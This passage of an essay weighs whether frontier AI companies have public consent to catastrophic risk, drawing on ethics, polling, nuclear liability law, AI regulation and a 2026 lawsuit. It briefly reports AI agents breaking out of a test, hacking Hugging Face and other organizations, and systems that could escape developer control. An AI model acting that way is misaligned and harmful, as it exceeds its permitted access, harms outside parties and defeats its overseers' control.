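In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström frames the case against the companies as a matter of asking permission. He imagines sitting in a taxi with his two closest relatives when a canal bridge begins to lift. Any sane passenger would refuse the driver's offer to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

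He then compares the driver with Sam Altman of OpenAI, who was about to release a new model, GPT-5. Häggström admits that the comparison is imperfect. Nobody knows the probability of disaster from a new model, GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, and 8 billion lives are at stake instead of four. The driver, unlike Altman, also asked first. Häggström thinks these differences together make Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's.

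This argument is weakest on the benefits. A passenger whose wife was dying in the back seat might tell the driver to jump, and some people think humanity is in that position because of disease, war and other threats. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would not consider a less than 2% chance of extinction a good enough reason to stop developing AI. He calls this limit his "Faust parameter", after the scholar who sold his soul to the devil for knowledge.

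Häggström declines to name his own threshold for acceptable risk, but warns against applying any threshold to one model at a time. If each release carried a 2% chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after about 35 releases. A company that judged each new model acceptable on its own would never notice that the total risk had become unacceptable.

Häggström is also cautious about calculations of expected deaths. A one in a million chance of killing everyone comes to 8,000 deaths on average, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. If the calculation includes the 10<sup>16</sup> people who might live in future, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate, it comes to 10 billion. But Häggström does not think such calculations prove the risk is forbidden, because philosophers still disagree about how to handle tiny probabilities of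 enormous losses. He leaves out future people because the people alive now are in danger, and he thinks arguing about distant descendants is an impractical detour.

GPT-5 came out the same month and caused no catastrophe. That is weak evidence against Häggström, since a gamble with a 1% chance of disaster usually turns out fine. He gives the older example of the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The three who studied the problem thought this very unlikely but wrote that further work was "highly desirable", and the project went ahead. Scientists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people in charge didn't know it then. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, instead of waiting for critics to show that it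 is large.

#### Why he gives up on individual consent

Häggström writes that, at first glance, it seems immoral for Altman to risk Häggström's life without his informed consent. But he doubts that the medical idea of informed consent extends to large engineering projects. A patient can refuse an operation without preventing anyone else from having one. If one person's refusal could stop an engineering project that affects everybody, much of the progress that made people richer would never have happened. Following Hansson, Häggström says it would be misleading to call the arrangement informed consent if nobody could refuse, because people would have no right to opt out.

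He still thinks the companies need collective consent from the population, reached democratically. Even if nothing catastrophic happens, he expects their plans to upset the whole labour market and transform society, and he thinks doing this without clear democratic approval would be unjust. He says this consent requires elections in which AI risk is at the centre of the campaign and voters who are well informed about it. In 2025 he thought neither condition was met.

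Collective consent in this sense differs from the consent in the argument's first premise because it binds people who voted no. A woman who votes against building superintelligence and loses has not given up her claim, but a process in which her vote counted as much as anyone else's could give the rest of society a reason to override it. A democratic decision in the United States would still leave out most of the people at risk, who live in other countries.

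### Consent to changing the climate

People have debated a similar problem in climate policy. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming, for instance by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. It would affect everybody, nobody could opt out, and it might help people who had never heard of it. In *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016), which Häggström discusses, Pak-Hang Wong distinguishes three meanings of consent and finds problems with each.

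A patient gives *explicit consent* by signing a form. A geoengineering project could not get such consent from billions of people, let alone from people not yet born. Wong adds that it is unclear how anyone could be informed when the science is so uncertain, or agree freely when they cannot opt out.

*Implied consent* is acceptance of a risk inferred from people's behaviour elsewhere. On this reasoning, a country that tolerates nuclear power stations has accepted any technology that is equally dangerous. This requires an objective measure of danger and assumes that people's values don't change between settings. Wong thinks it also lets whoever measures the danger make the decision. The comparison is especially weak for frontier AI, because engineers can study a reactor's parts and estimate how often they fail, whereas nobody has a validated estimate of the danger from superintelligence.

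*Hypothetical consent* is what people would agree to under suitable conditions, for example if they were rational and well informed. It's easy to obtain, since nobody has to be asked. But Wong notes the familiar objection that if an arrangement is good enough for rational people to agree to it, its merits may justify it without any mention of consent. People also disagree about what makes a good life, so they may never agree on which conditions are suitable.

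Wong warns against concluding too quickly from all this that the public have not consented, as a defender of the fourth premise might. People who insist on explicit consent often assume that democracy requires citizens to take part directly in decisions. Someone who thinks representatives should decide could accept much less, perhaps only that citizens would endorse the institutions making the choice. On that view, the public might consent to a risk through a legislature without any individual signing anything. So whether the premise is true depends partly on what counts as democratic consent, and on whether any legislature has made such a decision.

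Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), however, argue in *Earned Consent* that other considerations can override the need for states and their citizens to consent to solar geoengineering. The argument is easiest to accept in an emergency. If a heatwave were about to kill millions, a single government's refusal might not be a good enough reason to let them die.

An AI company could make a similar case if it had good evidence that delay would lead to more deaths than haste. But in overriding people's refusal, the company admits that they have refused. This does not refute the fourth premise, and the company must answer for what it is doing to people who still have their claims.

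### What people tell pollsters

Pollsters have asked about the public's refusal, including in several American polls in the autumn of 2026 on how fast AI should develop.

- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a survey by YouGov of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. It found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.
- Reuters and Ipsos questioned 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September. Some 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.
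- Quinnipiac University published a poll on 30 September. In it, 30% wanted to pause the development of powerful AI systems until someone could assess their safety, 47% wanted to slow it for the same reason, 14% wanted to keep the current pace and 5% wanted to speed up, the Egyptian news site El Balad reported.
- The Associated Press and the research organization NORC asked in September whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) presents the results, which were 64% for too fast, 27% for about right and 8% for too slow.

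The gap between 55% and Quinnipiac's combined 77% is probably due in large part to the questions. Quinnipiac gave people a reason to say yes by tying the slowdown to safety checks. Nearly a third of respondents to the Reuters poll gave no opinion. The timing also matters, because the polling came soon after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's post. In the Reuters poll, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. Anthropic had not yet published its prospectus, so none of the answers were reactions to it.

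The same surveys show some ambivalence. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% prioritized safety over staying in front, but 69% also thought it important that the United States keep competing with China. AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Although 73% of Quinnipiac respondents were concerned that future AI might threaten human survival, Quinnipiac's Brian O'Neill said in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

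#### Refusal and consent

These results are good evidence that the public have not quietly agreed. One sincere refusal is enough to disprove a company's claim that everyone accepts the risk, and the polls found a great many people who wanted a different course. The 30% who favoured a pause come closest to refusing, though even they might agree to the work after a proper safety check. The 47% who wanted to slow down seem to want the work done more carefully, which is not necessarily a refusal.

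The polls could not show consent even if 90% of Americans had wanted AI to develop faster. Their answers would not bind the other 10%, or the roughly 96% of humanity who live elsewhere. They would not be a very convincing waiver for the 90% either. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving at "about the right" speed is giving an opinion about technology policy, and may never have considered that AI could kill her. She also knows that her answer changes nothing, so she has little reason to think hard about it.

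Companies might point out that the public don't seem to care very much. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, though only 31% were confident that it would benefit humanity. In a test of messages on 1,063 people, those about extinction motivated people least in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children motivated people most. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize the public, so they had reasons to look for the messages that worked.

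They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect with dangers that nobody has experienced. If so, people's silence about extinction is weak evidence that they don't care about the risk, and even weaker evidence that they agree to it. Others may be silent because they see no point in speaking. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, talked to the Associated Press about self-driving trucks and the film *Terminator*, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

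## What could stand in for the public's consent

Theusch can't control AI on his own, but he can vote, and people who face a danger together often leave the decision to their elected representatives. A legislature's permission could therefore stand in for the public's consent. People have also suggested that using chatbots amounts to consent, or that companies could pay the people they endanger or make them part-owners. Hypothetical consent is no help, because what rational, well-informed people would agree to depends on how dangerous the technology is, which nobody knows.

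### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s the American government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, but the companies feared that one bad accident would ruin them. Insurers would cover each plant for only $60 million, while a 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident it considered could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage. Reactor makers told Congress that they couldn't risk their companies on the work. Limited liability already protected their shareholders' other savings, but not the companies' own assets.

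Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act the same year. It capped total liability for a single accident at $560 million, with $60 million from insurers and up to $500 million from the government. In the study's worst case, that would have paid for 8% of the property damage and left nothing for the families of the dead. Any further compensation would have depended on Congress.

While Duke Power was building two nuclear stations in North and South Carolina, 40 people who lived nearby sued to challenge the cap, together with an environmental group and a union. In 1977 a federal judge ruled the cap unconstitutional. He thought it made the people nearest a reactor bear the cost of an accident when the whole of society got the benefit.

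The Supreme Court reversed his decision in Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group (1978). None of the nine justices voted to strike down the cap. Chief Justice Warren Burger gave these reasons:

- Congress was regulating the economy, so judges should overturn the cap only if it was arbitrary or irrational. Encouraging companies to build power stations was a rational aim.
- The figure of $560 million was not arbitrary, because a costlier accident was very unlikely and Congress had promised to take whatever action was necessary if one happened.
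- Victims got a reasonable substitute for their ordinary right to sue. The money would certainly be there, and after a serious accident the operators would give up many of their usual legal defences. Without the Act, a victim might win her case against a bankrupt utility.

Burger argued that an elected Congress may decide how to divide the burdens and benefits of a useful technology, and that it had done so reasonably. The neighbours had gone to court because they had not agreed to the risk, and he did not claim otherwise.

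Congress has since moved most of the cost from taxpayers to the industry. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, reactor owners nationwide must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of about $25 million. This creates a fund of roughly $16 billion, and Congress has extended the scheme to 2065. The largest American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million, so no accident has yet reached the cap. The Japanese government estimates the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at well over $100 billion.

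The nuclear arrangement has strengths as a substitute for public consent. Congress debated a particular danger and voted on it. A company needed a licence to build a reactor, and neighbours could object at a hearing before it was granted. Voters near the plants could remove representatives who had supported the Act. The neighbours who sued kept their claims, and although they lost, the process had included them.

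Its main weakness is that the neighbours had much less bargaining power than the companies. The companies and their investors could refuse to take part, so Congress capped their liability. The neighbours could refuse only by moving away. A legislature can give genuine permission and still set terms that mostly suit the people whose money it needs.

### The law on frontier AI

No legislature has made a comparable decision about frontier AI. The European Union has come closest with its AI Act, which requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including loss of control, and to report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and order it to take a model off the European market. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits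 Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organizations. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents.

Even in Europe, a company doesn't need approval before it trains or releases a model. Under a code of practice that the European Commission has endorsed, each company writes its own criteria for how much systemic risk is acceptable and judges whether its model meets them. The AI Office can challenge the result, but no elected body has said what chance of catastrophe is low enough.

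The main American laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are about disclosure. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

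On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary federal agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for companies to commission outside safety checks and to track risks as they train and deploy models. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) notes that the accord sets no mandatory timeline or sanction.

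| | Must a company get permission first? | Can an authority stop it because of the danger? | Is there a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, within the EU | Yes |
| California and New York laws | No | No | Yes |
| White House accord | No | No | No |

Until Congress acts, the companies can say only that nobody has forbidden what they are doing. Congress may still act. Democrats won back control of it in November 2026 and have stressed the need to regulate AI, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News.

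#### Whether silence is permission

The law generally allows what no rule forbids, so an American company needs nobody's authorisation to train a more powerful model. The lack of a rule doesn't mean anyone has decided that the company should train it. In 1900 no federal law stopped American companies from selling morphine syrup for teething babies, but Congress had not considered the dangers and accepted them on the babies' behalf.

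Silence can sometimes be consent. In the 1970s, the philosopher A. John Simmons worked out the conditions using the example of a chairman who announces a new meeting time and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody speaks, everyone has agreed, because they know he is asking them, they have a reasonable time to answer, they can tell when that time is up, objecting is easy, and they won't suffer badly for it.

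The public's silence about AI fails most of these conditions. Nobody has asked the public whether it consents or set a deadline for answering, and a farmer in Kenya has no easy way to object to what a company does in San Francisco. An American can write to her representative, but she can't tell whether her letter counts as an answer.

A defender of the companies could reply that politicians have deliberately stayed silent. They have heard the warnings for years, held hearings, and mostly chosen not to restrict the technology. Newsom's veto was a decision, but it doesn't show that he accepted the danger the bill was meant to reduce. He rejected that particular bill partly because it covered only the largest models, whether or not people used them in risky settings.

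The companies have not always treated political inaction as an answer either. In 2025 a resident of Hawaii asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company showed it had adequate safety measures. OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to his Scientific American column *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, reposted by todayheadline. If courts must leave the question to Congress and Congress does not act, the decision stays with the company.

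Even a clear vote in Congress would leave out the 96% of people who live outside the United States. The roughly 155 million Americans who voted in the 2024 presidential election are under 2% of humanity. That exclusion mattered less in 1957, because most people an American reactor could hurt lived in the United States.

### Using chatbots

Some people think the public has agreed to AI the way people usually agree to a new technology, by using it. More than a billion people use chatbots every week. ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to OpenAI. Most people who use chatbots do so by choice, and newspapers around the world have reported the makers' warnings.

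The journalist Sigal Samuel answered this argument in a 2024 Vox article, "AI companies are trying to build god. Shouldn't they get our permission first?" She wrote that consent has to be informed, and that using a chatbot is not the same as agreeing to artificial general intelligence. People who ask ChatGPT for a recipe have chosen an existing tool, and most have given little thought to the general intelligence the companies hope to build.

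Her second point, about scope, seems decisive. A family that buys fireworks has accepted some danger in its own garden, but has not agreed to let the manufacturer store explosives beside a school. Even Evan Hubinger's estimate is about future systems rather than current ones, so someone could know exactly how dangerous today's chatbots are and still have agreed to almost none of the risk he fears.

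Users do explicitly agree to the terms of service. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a user to $100 or what she paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is more. This is a small private version of the Price-Anderson cap. It might stop a customer from recovering much if bad advice from ChatGPT spoiled her holiday. It doesn't apply to her neighbour, who never agreed to it, and in some countries a business can't use such a clause to escape liability for negligently causing a customer's death.

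A user who cancels her subscription is still in danger, as is an investor who sells her shares. A translator who refused to use Claude might also lose work to one who used it, so her use of it is poor evidence that she is glad it exists.

Someone who pays $200 a month for the best model and opposes any slowdown might have as little standing to object to the risk as the fund manager who lobbied against regulation. But that argument doesn't cover the roughly seven billion people who don't use chatbots in a given week.

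### Paying the people at risk

Nozick thought that a person may sometimes cross another's boundary without her consent, provided he fully compensates her, leaving her as well off as if he had never done it. If a builder's digger cracks a neighbour's garden wall, and the builder repairs it and pays her for the trouble, she may have little left to complain about.

Someone who plans to dig can first ask the person it would affect, but consent to a risk is harder to negotiate. A builder who swings a crane over a busy street can't know which passer-by a falling brick would hit. Nozick therefore considered three possible rules: forbid the risky activity, allow it if the builder pays the people he injures, or allow it if he pays everyone he exposes to the risk, whether or not a brick falls.

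Nozick saw a problem even with full compensation. If the builder had needed the neighbour's permission, she could have asked for a share of his profit, but if he only has to pay for the damage, he keeps all of it. Frontier AI could be worth trillions, and if companies only had to cover people's losses, a few of them could keep the rest without having to bargain.

Compensation fails altogether when the injury is death. If an engineered virus kills a woman, no payment can restore her to the position she would have been in. Her children might receive millions for some of what they lost, but the largest loss was hers. Price-Anderson has the same limit. Burger could call its fund a reasonable substitute for a lawsuit because neither can do more for the dead than pay their families.

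Companies could instead pay people in advance for the risk, as employers pay more for dangerous jobs. At the regulators' figure of $13 million per death prevented, each person would receive roughly $13 for a one in a million chance of death.

| Chance of death | Payment per person | Total for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $13 | $104 billion |
| 0.38% (the superforecasters' estimate for extinction this century) | $49,400 | $395 trillion |
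| 10% | $1.3 million | $10,400 trillion |

The smallest total is more than Anthropic raised from its public offering. The middle one is more than three years of world output, and the largest is more than 80 years of it. The figures for the bigger risks are probably too low, because people who would accept $13 to take on a tiny risk usually want far more than 100,000 times as much for one that is 100,000 times greater, and many would refuse any amount.

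The figure also comes from a rich country. A poor farmer might accept much less than an American for the same risk, so a company that paid people what they would accept would find it cheapest to endanger the poorest. In any case, sending people $13 doesn't get their consent if they can't refuse the risk the way a worker can turn down a dangerous job.

A company could compensate people for extinction only by paying them in advance, which could let them enjoy the money while they lived. But at the higher risks, no payment could make everyone better off at once, because people would have to buy the goods from one another. A company can compensate a village with things that the rest of the world produces, but if it had to compensate all 8 billion people, there would be no one else to produce them.

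### Giving the public a stake

If the public can't be paid enough, perhaps they could share the profits. In 2021 Sam Altman proposed something similar, a fund that would tax large American companies partly in their own shares and distribute the proceeds to every adult citizen. Frontier AI companies have since proposed similar ideas for dealing with lost jobs. In October 2025 Anthropic listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among the policies governments might consider if the economic effects were severe. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI produces, including people who own no investments.

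Public ownership could answer one of Hansson's complaints, that a few owners get most of the gains while everyone shares the danger, though only modestly at first. If Anthropic gave away a tenth of its shares, they would be worth about $110 billion at the offer price. That is about $320 for each American, or $14 for each person on earth. By the calculation above, $14 is roughly the price of a one in a million chance of death. The shares might become worth far more, but mainly if nothing went badly wrong.

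People who own a share they didn't choose haven't consented even to its financial risk. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns on average about 1.5% of the world's listed companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, so a baby born in Oslo today has an indirect interest in several frontier AI companies. She hasn't accepted the risk that their shares will fall, let alone a risk to her life. Her position is like that of the teacher whose pension fund bought Anthropic shares, though the teacher at least chose the job that came with the pension.

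Suppose the government sent every adult a certificate for ten shares in an AI company, with a form for returning it. People who kept the certificate would have accepted a gift, and perhaps the chance that it would turn out to be worthless. Few would think that cashing a dividend gave up their right not to be killed, and the government would be misleading them if it treated keeping the certificate as giving up that right. People who returned the certificate would face the same danger from AI and receive no dividend.

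Ownership might matter more if it came with control. In 2025 the American government took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it block decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. A government with a golden share in a frontier AI company could veto the training of a model it thought too dangerous. Permission would come from the government choosing not to use its veto, so this is really a form of legislation. A public fund that held Anthropic's Class A shares could not veto anything, because the founders can outvote all of those shares.

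Public ownership could also make refusal harder. A government that pays pensions out of AI dividends would lose money if it slowed AI down, and so would its voters. A national fund would give an entire electorate the same conflict of interest as the translator who bought shares as a hedge against losing her job.

### Refusing through the courts

The Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies on 12 November 2026, a week before Anthropic's shares began trading. The four non-profits cite Anthropic's insurance warning in their lawsuit. Their lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

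#### The legal grounds

The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows lawsuits over unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control.

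*AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of violating California's policies of promoting safe frontier AI, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from intruders. The first policy may be the hardest to use because SB 53 doesn't forbid anyone to build a model. The plaintiffs would be asking a judge to find a ban that the legislature didn't write.

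A *public nuisance* is something that harms the health, safety or comfort of a whole community, such as a factory that poisons the air. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the plaintiffs point to possible future harm and to past incidents, including one in July when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The past incidents make the better legal case, because courts are usually reluctant to stop a nuisance that hasn't happened yet unless it is very likely. A 10% chance of extinction would be an intolerable risk by almost any ordinary standard, but a judge could still find the harm too unlikely.

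Athrappully notes that the plaintiffs cite a California law that bars developers from defending themselves by saying that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

The plaintiffs also had to show that they were entitled to sue. Since 2004, private parties have been able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The plaintiffs told the court that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, Boston 25 News reported. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy.

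Courts are used to hearing from people who have already suffered some particular harm, but extinction is a future harm that would fall on everyone. People who fear it must therefore complain about their budgets instead. Similarly, the neighbours in Duke Power feared a meltdown, but Burger let them into court because the plants would warm the lakes where they swam and fished and would release small amounts of radiation.

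#### What they want the court to order

According to EconoTimes, the plaintiffs want an order barring the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best ones on the day of the complaint, and from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable systems. People could keep using existing models, so the order would not affect most of what the billion weekly users have chosen.

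Plaintiffs might ask for a court order instead of damages because they doubt a company could pay. Another reason is that private plaintiffs can't get damages under this law, though they can get back money that a company wrongly took from them.

#### The companies' own warnings

Much of the complaint consists of the defendants' own statements. The plaintiffs quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", Amodei's 25% estimate, and Elon Musk's 2023 statement that AI could destroy civilization. They argue that the companies therefore know about the danger and know that they have no reliable way to control it.

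The warnings are good evidence of knowledge of the risk, but weaker evidence of its size. Altman followed his by saying there would be great companies in the meantime, and the man who sued OpenAI in Hawaii thought Altman was probably joking. Amodei's 25% includes bad outcomes short of extinction. Athrappully reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of assigning "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to devastation, including everyone's death, but the published odds are mostly the personal guesses of people who work at the companies.

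Anthropic's warnings to investors help protect it from investor lawsuits, but members of the public who sue over harm can use the same warnings to show that the company knew the risks it was exposing them to.

#### The companies' replies

Meta declined to comment on the lawsuit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters, but their earlier statements suggest some of what they might say. On 10 August Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that people had feared every great advance and that each had ended in more shared prosperity. He also objected to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe. His objection has some force here, because a court order freezing five American companies at their current level would not bind a developer in China.

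Other companies might say that they are already being careful. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reported that Altman, Amodei and Musk all expressed support for an industrywide slowdown in the autumn. But companies could be sued for agreeing to slow down as well as for racing. A separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to a CBS report cited by Bot Mutiny.

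Florida has already made a similar demand of OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued the company in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards, and that governments should make rules for the whole industry, not for one company. The judge had not yet ruled on Florida's request when the non-profits sued. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, asking for financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless the company could ensure that they were aligned with human values.

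#### Who is refusing

As of 13 November, the day after the non-profits filed their case, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling, and no defendant had filed a response. Defendants in California usually have 30 days to answer after receiving the papers.

The non-profits have no more authority from the public than Anthropic's investors do. Nobody elected Public Citizen, and a sick person who wants the companies to move faster could fairly object that it doesn't represent them. The state attorneys general have a better claim to represent the public, since voters elect most of them, though each represents only one state.

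But people need less authority to object to a danger than to accept it on someone else's behalf. A passer-by may shout at a driver who is about to reverse over a child, and may even take his keys, without asking the child's parents, but she has no right to tell him to go ahead. The non-profits are in a similar position, except that a freeze would burden other people, so they need a judge to weigh that burden before a freeze takes effect.

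If the judge dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had lost too little money, or because the question belonged to Congress, the companies could continue, but they still wouldn't have permission from anyone they were endangering.
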